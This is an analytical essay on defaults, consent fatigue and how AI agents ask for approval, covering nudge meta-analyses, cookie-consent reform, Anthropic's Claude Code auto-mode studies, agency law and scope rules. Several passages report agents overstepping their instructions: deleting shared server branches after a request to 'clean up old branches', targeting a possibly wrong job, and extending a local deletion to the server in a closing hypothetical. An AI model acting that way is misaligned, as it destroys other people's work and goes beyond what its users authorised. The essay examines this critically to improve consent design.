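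To see which mechanism mattered, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design suggested endorsement, ease and endowment. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs, though the endowment result weakened in a further check. Ease made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied effort much, so it may still matter. Effort can vary a great deal outside the laboratory. Chile, for example, at one point replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. The ratings are also limited because the coders relied on descriptions of the studies and did not ask participants what they had thought.

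A wider dispute began in 2022 over nudges, which steer choices without forbidding any option or changing its price much. Defaults are nudges, as are reminders, labels and smaller plates. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) averaged 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. They also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

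Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied that this bias was the main finding. After they corrected for it, the average effect fell to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work. Szászi and colleagues used a different correction and got −0.01.

The corrections assume that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve, spread evenly around their average. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes this assumption. If the curve centres near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, the corrections treat the missing negative results as unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired, so the data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

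Replication Index also points out that the models imply wide variation in true effects, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, and that the positive effects average 0.26 to 0.44. This second argument is less persuasive than it sounds, because the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero always averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation. Effects that vary this much would therefore produce a sizeable average among the positive ones even if a nudge picked at random had an expected effect of zero. That average is useful only to a planner who can tell beforehand which nudges will have positive effects.

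Publication bias is still a reasonable worry. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such ideas for government. The academic trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the nudge units' trials by 1.4. They attribute much of the gap to selective publication of small academic studies. But the nudge units mostly tested letters, emails and reminders, so their low average is weak evidence about defaults.

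The evidence for defaults has held up better in the dispute than the evidence for most nudges. Szászi and colleagues saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, but named defaults as an exception. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their own collection of studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, although they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. The pension research is even harder to dismiss because it compares thousands of employees hired shortly before and after a change in the default. Choi and colleagues cut the estimate of long-run savings by three quarters, but they do not dispute that automatic enrolment gets many more people into a plan.

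The average is a poor forecast for any particular default, though, because the effect can depend on things like how long people have to decide. In four experiments, White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that a default had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. A user who gets an agent's question as a phone notification between two meetings is probably closer to the hurried condition. The default may have less influence if the user has a week to answer and spends some of that time thinking about the question.

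### When an AI system supplies the default

There is little direct evidence on how often people keep a default set by an AI agent, so nobody can yet estimate it reliably. An experiment would settle the question if the same agent offered the same contracts to many users, with renewal as the default for a random half and switching as the default for the rest, and researchers counted how many in each group kept the default.

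The closest evidence on defaults set by AI agents comes from the book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where an assistant's active promotion of books influenced people far more than the order in which it listed them. The promoted books were not defaults, because nothing happened if a shopper stayed silent. But the result suggests that an endorsement can also influence people when it comes from an AI system.

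It also gives some reason to doubt that disclosure helps, since the promotion worked despite labels and an advance warning. Something similar happened with an ordinary default in a second version of the appliance experiment. Half of the participants first read a notice explaining that preselection influences people and in which direction, and they chose about as many green appliances as those who had not read it. More than a third of the people who received the notice could not correctly answer a question about it afterwards, but the default had just as much effect on those who could.

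A notice like that tells people that they may be influenced but gives them no reason to want anything else. Someone who likes the green dishwasher can read it, agree with it and keep the dishwasher. A specific disclosure, such as "The provider ticked this box, and the plan costs £27 without it", corrects the belief that the agent recommended the package, which endorsement depends on. It also saves the user from making the comparison. It may well work better than a general warning, but that is a guess until somebody tests it with an agent.

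Endorsement is the mechanism most likely to carry over in full. Ease should carry over where it comes from avoiding thought, and this effect may grow as people delegate more decisions they would rather not think about. Ease that comes from avoiding physical effort should matter less, but only if the agent makes refusing as easy as agreeing. Endowment will probably matter most when the user already has a contract, a subscription or a regular order.

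Trust could also change with experience. A user who has twice found an unwanted extra on the bill may start checking every message, much as employees in the pension studies learned to refuse the annual increase. A user whose agent has got ten small purchases right may instead stop reading the messages, and so approve a two-year contract as the eleventh purchase without noticing.

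## Why people stop reading requests for approval

A user who approves an agent's eleventh purchase without reading the message may be acting sensibly, because ten correct purchases are some evidence that the next will be correct too. Another user may not care which brand of printer paper arrives, and a third may press "yes" out of habit before noticing what the message is about. All three give the same "yes", but they need different things from the agent.

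### Habituation, indifference and trust

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps repeating. People who move next to a railway stop noticing the trains after a while, without deciding to ignore them. When requests for permission keep repeating, people give less attention to each one, which is called consent fatigue. A habituated person still cares about the answer and would refuse a bad request if they noticed it.

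Reading every word of a request wouldn't change an indifferent person's decision to approve it. Some people are indifferent because the options seem equally good, and others because they think their answer changes nothing, which is sometimes true. *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the privacy company Privado found that 56% of the European sites it checked kept tracking visitors who had rejected cookies.

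Reasonable trust is a judgment that reading costs more than it saves. Reading a request is worth the trouble roughly when

p × q × L > c

Reading a request for approval is worthwhile if the time it saves on average exceeds the time it takes to read. The average saving is the chance that the request is bad, times the chance that the reader would notice, times the time lost by approving a bad one. Suppose a request takes 10 seconds to read, one in a thousand is bad, and a reader spots half of the bad ones. If a bad one takes an hour to fix, reading saves only 1.8 seconds on average, so it isn't worthwhile unless mistakes are more serious, such as one that destroys two eight-hour days of work, where reading saves about 29 seconds.

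People can reasonably skip most requests if they can tell at a glance which few to read. That is hard when every request appears in the same box with the same buttons, and it gets harder as people see the box repeatedly and pay less attention to it.

An unusual request helps to tell well-founded trust, indifference and habituation apart. Someone whose trust is well founded should stop at it, an indifferent person will see it and approve it anyway, and a habituated person won't see it. Asking people what they just approved would help to distinguish the last two.

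### Phones, browsers and cookie banners

Researchers noticed the problem long before AI agents. In 2012, Android phones showed a list of permissions before people installed an app. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of people paid attention to the list, and that 3% of respondents to an online survey correctly answered three questions about what the permissions meant. Most people would therefore have misunderstood some of the list even if they had read it.

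People evidently don't ignore every browser warning. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt counted responses to more than 25 million warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of those about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through a third. For warnings about malicious sites, Chrome users clicked through about a quarter and Firefox users about a tenth. A warning's design and its record of false alarms probably both affect whether people heed it.

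These figures don't show that repetition caused the inattention, but a 2015 study by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They showed people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the visual areas of the brain dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, and dropped less if the warning changed its appearance.

Nearly everyone in Europe gets repeated requests for consent from cookie banners. According to Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's plan to tackle 'cookie fatigue'*, roughly 54% of Europeans press "accept" and 26% press "deny" without much thought, so people can refuse as automatically as they accept. The European Commission estimates that a system with fewer banners would save €4.98 billion a year in productivity, based on multiplying website visits by the seconds people spend clicking. Markeviciute reasonably suspects the figure is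 too high, since people would have spent few of those seconds working.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed reforming the rules on cookie consent in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal acknowledges "consent fatigue and the proliferation of cookie banners", as the law firm Taylor Wessing points out. People would be able to refuse with a single click, and a site would then have to wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. They could also set their choice once in the browser, and websites would have to respect it.

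The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, announced its own position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council kept the one-click refusal, cut the six months to four and dropped the browser setting. It also listed more purposes for which a site would not need consent, such as counting its own visitors anonymously. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany thought three months was long enough and voted against the final position, as did Austria and Estonia.

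Nothing has changed for users yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the three institutions will negotiate. Under the Council's text, member states would then have 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law.

The browser setting was the part most likely to reduce fatigue, because one considered answer could have replaced hundreds of automatic ones. A four-month pause on each site does little for someone who visits dozens of sites a week. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reported that nineteen digital rights groups urged lawmakers in September to keep the Commission's plan. Opponents have a serious concern that a few browser makers would control how everyone gives consent.

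### What Anthropic found in Claude Code

Coding agents can ask for permission far more often than websites do. In its manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, which can mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. But when Claude Code presented a plan for a piece of work, they rejected it 39% of the time. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex.

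Many users had also chosen to be asked less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all requests.

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

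Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The totals that Anthropic published are enough to reconstruct how the two kinds of review overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
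|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

When people reviewed commands in this way, they added very little protection beyond auto mode. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed, so requiring both reviews would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, rating the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

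On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It did not change pinned settings, including those fixed by a team's administrator. Users who had chosen a different default might see one prompt asking whether to switch, and according to Anthropic's documentation, declining leaves their setting unchanged. The documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations under American health-privacy rules.

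### How well the evidence supports the change

The 97% figure is the weakest part of the case, because a high approval rate is what one would expect when most requests are safe. If b is the share of requests that are dangerous, then

approval rate = (1 − b) × (share of safe requests approved) + b × (share of dangerous requests approved)

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without looking would approve 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes them. Both rates are higher than the 97% that Anthropic observed in Claude Code. If one in a thousand is right, most of the refusals there had little to do with danger, and users were probably turning down things like a library they didn't want.

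The tester study is much better evidence, because it measures how often people approve a dangerous request. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk. Some may have noticed the command and approved it for a fairly good reason, that it would only affect a test machine, and the study counts them together with those who never looked. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made some testers more careful than usual. Having nothing to lose seems likely to have had the larger effect, so developers working on their own projects probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous requests, but nobody has measured how much more.

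The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation well. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people early and late. Unless the vendor randomly chose when each tester saw the command, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Even early in a session, five in six testers approved the dangerous command. If everyone had stayed as alert as they were at the start, about 179 of the 1,053 testers would have refused, instead of 143. Some had presumably learned to click through requests before the study began, and others may not have understood what they were reading.

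Permission requests can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and file systems and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request contained too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Even a fully alert person who reads only that line learns almost nothing about what will happen.

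The comparison of real sessions is observational. People chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have done so because they were working on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system tends to flag sessions in which auto mode blocked an action, the added harmless cases would lower the auto mode group's rate. Anthropic's result is in the same direction as the tester study's, but it can't show how much harm auto mode itself prevented.

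Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because an agent that stops less often is more pleasant to use and gets more done. The company reports that business customers in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but that comparison has the same weakness, since keen users may be the first to adopt a new mode. However, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the automated review, which removes one obvious motive. And a gap of 800 commands to 6 is too large to put down to a favourable choice of examples.

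The company's interest may matter more for its choice of comparison. It tested automated review against the requests that Claude Code already showed people. A company that wanted to keep people involved might have started by testing fewer requests, or requests that stated the consequence in plain words.

Independent studies support part of Anthropic's account. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were judging themselves. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

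In the same survey, about 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Someone with well-founded trust would be selective in this way, although the tester study gives some reason to doubt that people do this as often as they think. Experienced users also seem to shift their attention away from approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A person who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may be supervising it better than one who approves every step.

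People can also judge requests fairly well when the requests are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They nearly always allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only a fifth allowed a public post announcing that the user was away.

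That is far better than 13.6%, but the studies differ in almost every respect. Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language and made 18 decisions in about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions they saw were excessive. A coding agent might produce one dangerous command after hundreds of harmless ones, which is much harder to catch. Still, Yan's result is evidence that people can review what an agent does.

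### Why plans get more scrutiny than single steps

The gap between 39% and 3% looks like strong evidence that people read plans and ignore single requests, but part of it is arithmetic. A plan bundles many choices, and one bad choice is enough to send it back. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and a plan contains 16 of them. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is

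1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

So a user who gave plans and single steps the same attention could produce both of Anthropic's rejection rates. The close match is a coincidence, because real plans vary in length and their steps are not independent. But the example shows that the two rates can't be compared directly.

Refusing a plan also means something different from refusing a single command. In Claude Code, the option for turning down a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user can then say what to change. Many of the 39% probably liked most of the plan and wanted to adjust it. A user who refuses a single command more often wants to stop it.

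People can be expected to pay more attention to a plan than to requests to approve each step. Plans arrive less often, so people have less chance to get used to them. They also come before the work starts, when changes are easy to make, whereas a user who refuses the fortieth step of a job has to work out how that affects the thirty-nine already done.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information. Most requests in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least. A plan is also written in terms of what the user wanted, so someone who asked for a faster website can judge "compress the images" far more easily than the command that does it.

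An agent that handles a home internet contract does better to send one message than many. If it asked permission to open the provider's site, log in, read the contract, visit a comparison site and fill in an address, the user would stop reading well before the request to sign. It could instead do all of that without asking, then send a single message with the prices, the contract lengths and the engineer's visit. But the agent may later find something the message didn't mention, such as a £40 connection fee, and the user may then seem to have approved more than they did.

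### Whether removing requests solves the problem

Automated review is clearly an improvement for some users. A quarter of Claude Code's sessions started with almost no checks, and no one was reviewing actions to protect those users. According to Anthropic, constant requests for approval pushed the engineering teams at Gusto, a payroll company, towards working that way. Since mid-May, auto mode has refused at least one action in about 10% of their sessions.

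However, the new default doesn't apply to anyone who has saved the mode without checks as their own default, though the single question might persuade them to change. Respecting a saved choice is generally right, since the company can't know why the person made it. But this means the change mostly affects people who had never chosen, and they will probably stay with auto mode for the same reasons that people stay with other defaults. A high rate of use will therefore be weak evidence that they have considered the choice.

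Asking people only once whether they want the new setting keeps the question from adding to their fatigue. But in manual mode, Claude Code's requests to run a command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and changes the mode for that session. Someone who declined when first asked may therefore see the offer again many times a day, usually when they want to get on with their work. If they do switch, one keyboard shortcut returns the session to manual mode.

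Removing requests also removes the most convenient measure of fatigue, the approval rate. When people were approving 97% of requests, Anthropic could see that something might be wrong and run a study to find out. Under auto mode, people approve so few requests that the rate can't show whether they are watching the agent's work and checking the results, as many people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they do, or have stopped paying attention.

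People may not notice a loss of protection either. In Yan's experiment, a second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had mostly chosen "ask", and they approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Both groups felt about equally in control.

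This counts against the theory that people are more attentive when they get fewer requests. People who had written rules may have relaxed because they felt the rules already protected them. The comparison is a little uncertain, because some excessive actions never reached people who had chosen "never", and Yan recruited part of the rules group later without random assignment. Even so, it provides no evidence that attention recovers when the number of requests falls.

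It is also unclear how well people review the requests that remain under auto mode. Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. By then something unusual is happening, and the user may not have looked at the screen for an hour. Anthropic could test this by planting dangerous commands among these rarer requests, as it did in its tester study, and seeing whether people catch more than 13.6% of them.

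Automated review can also replace only part of a request for approval. A request lets someone catch a dangerous action, which software may well do better. It also lets them decide what they want, which matters more when an agent spends their money. An automated reviewer might stop a payment to a fraudulent website, but there would be no safety reason for it to stop a genuine renewal at £38 a month. A user who would rather have the £27 offer still has to read the message.

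## When a new decision may be presented as carrying on

The user will read the message about the £38 renewal more carefully if it looks like a decision. "Your provider is offering another year at £38. Do you want it?" makes it clear that the user has a choice to make. "Shall I keep your internet going as usual?" leads to the same contract but sounds as if the user has already decided. The second wording is an example of continuation framing, which presents a decision as carrying on with something already chosen.

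It is often fine for an agent to present a new decision as continuing an earlier one. An instruction would be of little use if it covered only the next action, and someone who gets the same groceries every Thursday doesn't want to approve the bread each week. But it can be hard to tell when an earlier "yes" covers what the agent is about to do.

### The forms it takes

Agents usually ask "Shall I continue?" partway through a task, often without naming the next step. After an agent has compared internet offers, continuing could mean checking two more providers or signing a contract. A user who has just read a list of prices might assume it means more checking.

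An agent that asks "Same as last time?" relies on the user remembering last time. The previous grocery order may have included food for a party, and the hotel from last year's trip may have had building work outside. "Renew" has a similar problem, because it suggests that the old contract simply gets longer, when the customer may be accepting a new price and another minimum term.

A user who selects "Don't ask again" is deciding about requests they haven't seen yet. The option tends to appear when they are trying to finish something else, and it may be unclear whether it covers this file, every file in the folder or any command of the same type.

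An agent can also treat a later step as part of a plan the user has already approved, and might then take it without asking. Suppose a user approves a plan to move a website to a new host that includes the line "tidy up the old hosting". The user took this to mean closing the account, but the agent takes it to include deleting the backups.

All of these wordings make the user more likely to agree, for the same reasons people keep defaults. Changing the existing arrangement feels like giving something up, and a default looks like advice. Here the advice seems to come from the user's own past self, which people probably have less reason to suspect than they would a seller.

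### What the label does on its own

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured the effect of such a label by giving nearly 500 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and had to choose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Other students read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and that they could leave it there or move it at almost no cost. The existing investment varied between versions, but the options were otherwise the same.

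Options generally became more popular when they were the status quo, and the advantage grew with the number of alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser applied their results to an election between two candidates who would tie if neither held the office. They predicted that if one were the incumbent, that candidate would win by 59% to 41%. A candidate who would get only 39% of the vote without incumbency could still win narrowly as the incumbent.

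In *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the scenarios with two groups of Americans recruited online, one of 311 people and one of 316. They found strong evidence of the bias in three scenarios, including a decision about how to allocate a budget. The exception was the choice of a car's colour, perhaps because people already know which colours they like.

An agent can often choose which option to describe as carrying on. If the user once asked it to look into cheaper providers, "Shall I carry on and switch?" is as natural a question as "Shall I carry on with your current provider?" Suppose 100 users were evenly split between renewing and switching, and they responded like the voters in the prediction. Then 59 would renew if the agent described renewing as carrying on, and 41 would renew if it described switching that way, so 18 users would sign a different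 contract because of the wording.

These decisions were imaginary, so the exact figures may not carry over to real contracts. Renewing a real contract can also be sensible, since it spares the user an engineer's visit. Samuelson and Zeckhauser removed such practical reasons to stay, so their result shows how much the label can matter without them.

The students in the investment scenario had also never chosen the existing investment, which their great-uncle had picked. A label can therefore make people keep an option they never chose, so a "yes" to "as usual?" is poor evidence that the user ever wanted the usual arrangement.

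### What the law of agency adds

Lawyers have long had to decide how far an instruction reaches when one person acts for another. The American Law Institute summarised the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often follow. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the person it acts for, called the principal, wants it to act that way, based on what the principal has expressed. This authority covers steps necessary or incidental to the principal's aims. Someone told to switch internet provider can therefore give the new company the address without asking.

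The agent's belief that the principal agrees must be reasonable when the agent acts, so a "yes" from March may not be enough in September. The agent's authority also ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree, even if the principal hasn't withdrawn that authority. A human assistant who learns that the principal is moving abroad next month shouldn't rely on an old instruction to keep the broadband going.

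Agents also have a duty to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know the principal would want, or that are material to their duties. This duty is separate from authority. A human assistant whom the user has told to renew every year may well have authority to accept £38, but writing only "Renewed as usual" would still leave out something the user would presumably want to know.

Past silence can also be evidence of permission. Under the institute's previous summary, the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, a principal who accepts a series of acts indicates that the agent may do similar things in future. Ten weekly grocery orders without a complaint are some evidence that the eleventh is welcome. But this depends on the principal knowing about the earlier orders. If they have stopped reading the agent's messages, their silence should count for much less.

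These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, because American law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. European law also gives an AI agent no legal personality (Rida, 2025, *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*). An agent's click binds the user only within the authority the user granted, unless the other side had good reason to believe that the agent was allowed to act, which is called apparent authority. A user whose agent exceeded its authority may therefore have to honour the contract.

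Rida places subscription renewal at the second of four levels of delegation, among routine tasks that an agent can carry out within a spending cap or a list of approved services. That seems right for a streaming service whose price hasn't changed. But a cap alone is a weak safeguard for the internet contract, because with a limit of £40 a month, the agent could renew at £38 without telling the user about the £27 offer.

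The European Union's planned digital identity wallet could let a seller check a limit like this. In Rida's example, the wallet carries a statement that "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". This would protect the user from some large mistakes, but it would do little to show whether the user wanted this particular purchase.

### Consent to a purpose

A user who agrees to a goal doesn't automatically agree to everything that would help to reach it. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), for example, Anna Mohr had consented to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. The operation was skilful and served the purpose she had come for, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that her consent didn't cover it.

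Philosophers have tried to explain why. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that people consent to an action under a particular description, not to everything it involves or leads to. Tom Dougherty argues in *The Scope of Consent* (2021) that the scope of a person's consent depends on the evidence about how to interpret the consent they expressed. On either view, the surgeon couldn't rely on Mohr's wish to hear better.

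However, an agent that never relied on the user's purpose would be useless, because it would have to ask before opening each web page. The law's category of incidental steps covers most such actions. A user who wants a cheaper contract expects the agent to read price lists, but would be surprised if it agreed to a two-year contract with a new company.

The purpose of a permission is a safer guide to what it excludes than to what it includes. If the user gave the agent a card number to pay the internet bill, that purpose is a good reason not to use the card for anything else. It is a much weaker reason to buy a faster router with the card, even though the router would improve the connection. An agent that reads a permission too narrowly asks the user an unnecessary question, whereas one that reads it too broadly may cost them money.

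### Agreeing on a scope in advance

Making a "yes" specific at the start can help avoid arguments about it later. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) required agents to act within a scope that they and the user both understood. The scope set out which smaller goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable (including time and money spent), and when the agent had to stop and ask. It also had an expiry time, after which the agent had to stop until the user confirmed a new scope.

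The agent has to stay inside these limits even if going beyond them seems best for the user. If it can't finish within them, or could do much better with more freedom, it should say so and ask. Under this rule, Mohr's surgeon would have woken her and asked before doing an operation she hadn't agreed to.

OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to book a business trip from San Francisco to London. Before booking, the assistant lists what it plans to do. It will look for non-stop flights and a hotel near Canary Wharf, spend no more than $4,000, use the saved travel account and finish within 24 hours. If it later finds only a $4,600 itinerary, it can't treat this as part of the trip the user approved.

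The weakness is that the assistant chose the $4,000 limit, because the user hadn't mentioned a budget. A proposed limit is another default, and a user who answers "sounds good" may have thought about the dates but not the budget. The list is still much better than "Shall I go ahead?", since the user can see the number and change it.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) compares the new text with the August version. An agent now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that would harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The comparison doesn't mention the rule about an agreed scope, so the 2025 wording is best read as a detailed statement of the idea and not as OpenAI's current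 text.

The rule on side effects also has less authority than before. In August it was at the root level, where no instruction could override it, and it is now at the user level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports that, according to Anthropic's Claude Opus, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. It may matter more when a business runs the agent. In the 2025 version, developers as well as users could explicitly override user-level rules, and Mowshowitz found the order of authority essentially unchanged, so a broadband company could presumably tell its agent not to dwell on side effects.

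OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address. This should make them better at filling in details, but it also makes it easier for a model to conclude that the user would have agreed. As a safeguard, the revised text (quoted by Mowshowitz) says that a model can help the user reflect but should not treat its prediction of what they might decide as "a decision the user has already made".

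### When a remark looks like approval

Models do make this mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a test of auto mode's reviewer that included 52 real actions in which the coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer let 17% of them through, or about nine.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't mentioned overwriting the project's history, which the agent might do as part of the clean-up. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, but Anthropic points out that one approval isn't a pattern. Rewording the reviewer's instructions didn't produce a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

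In a related case from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, which can be on a programmer's own computer or on a server that a team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

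Nine misses are too few to show how common the error is. But it is easy to make, because the remark was about the right subject and sounded like permission. The reviewer had to check whether the remark covered this action and its consequences.

### A five-part test

The following test combines these ideas. No court, regulator or developer has adopted it in this form. An agent may present a new decision as carrying on if it meets all five conditions:

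1. The user really made the earlier choice. They said it or selected it, and the agent did not infer it from a passing remark, copy it from a web page or take it from a default that the user never noticed.
2. The new step is of the same kind and scale. It costs about as much, commits the user for about as long, is about as easy to undo and affects the same people.
3. Nothing material has changed around the choice. The user's situation and the available alternatives are much as they were. A change is material if it could reasonably lead this user to answer differently.
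4. The agent states any material difference in the step itself, in the question or right next to it.
5. Stopping is as easy as going on. If one word continues the arrangement, one word should also end or pause it.

An agent that fails the test may still offer the option, or even recommend it, but has to present it as a new decision, alongside the main alternatives. The last condition applies a broader idea of symmetry to the case of carrying on.

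If a new decision differs in kind or scale from what the user chose, the agent may not present it as carrying on, even if it states the difference. "Continuing with your travel booking, now including a £900 upgrade" is honest, but the user never chose anything like the upgrade. The fourth condition is for smaller differences, where the old choice is still a good guide to what the user wants but they might have a reason to object.

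### A renewal at a higher price

The user with the expiring contract did choose the provider. But renewing would raise the price from £30 to £38 a month, an increase of 27%, or £96 over a year, which is hard to call the same scale. Another company also offers a £27 deal that may not have existed when the user signed up. The agent should therefore present the renewal as a new decision, for example: "Your contract ends in three weeks. If you do nothing, it renews at £38, which is £8 more than you pay now. Another provider charges £27 but needs to send an engineer. You could also cancel. Which would you like?"

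If the renewal price were £30.50 and there were no better offer, the agent could fairly ask, "Renew for another year at £30.50, up 50p?" It could also renew without asking if the user had said, "Just renew it every year, I don't care what it costs," because the user would already have made the choice the agent is relying on. The agent should still tell them the new price.

Small increases can add up, however. If the price rises by 4% a year, no single renewal looks like much of a change, but after six renewals the user pays about 27% more:

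1.04⁶ ≈ 1.27

An agent that always compares the new price with last year's would miss a large increase that built up through small yearly ones. It should compare the new price with the last price the user actually considered, because the user's decision at that price is the one the agent claims to be carrying on.

### A grocery order with a substitution

Suppose a user's standing weekly order includes oat milk. The usual brand is out of stock, and the agent picks another for 20p more. The user set up the order, the new item serves the same use at nearly the same price, and nothing else has changed. The agent can make the substitution without holding up the order to ask, and mention it when it confirms the order, as long as the user can easily remove the item.

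Replacing oat milk with almond milk is a closer call. Most people who drink oat milk could probably put up with almond milk for a week, but for someone with a nut allergy it is a different kind of product. Whether a substitute is the same kind of product depends on why the user chose the original, which the agent may know or be able to guess. If it can't tell, leaving the milk out and telling the user is usually the smaller mistake.

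A user who has written "no substitutions" has removed the agent's authority to make them. Sending the other oat milk would then be wrong, even with a clear notice and even if the agent is confident the user would like it.

### A local deletion that becomes a remote one

Suppose a programmer gives an agent permission to delete twelve old branches on their own computer. After deleting them, the agent finds branches with the same names on the team's server. It writes, "Continuing the clean-up on the server," and deletes those too.

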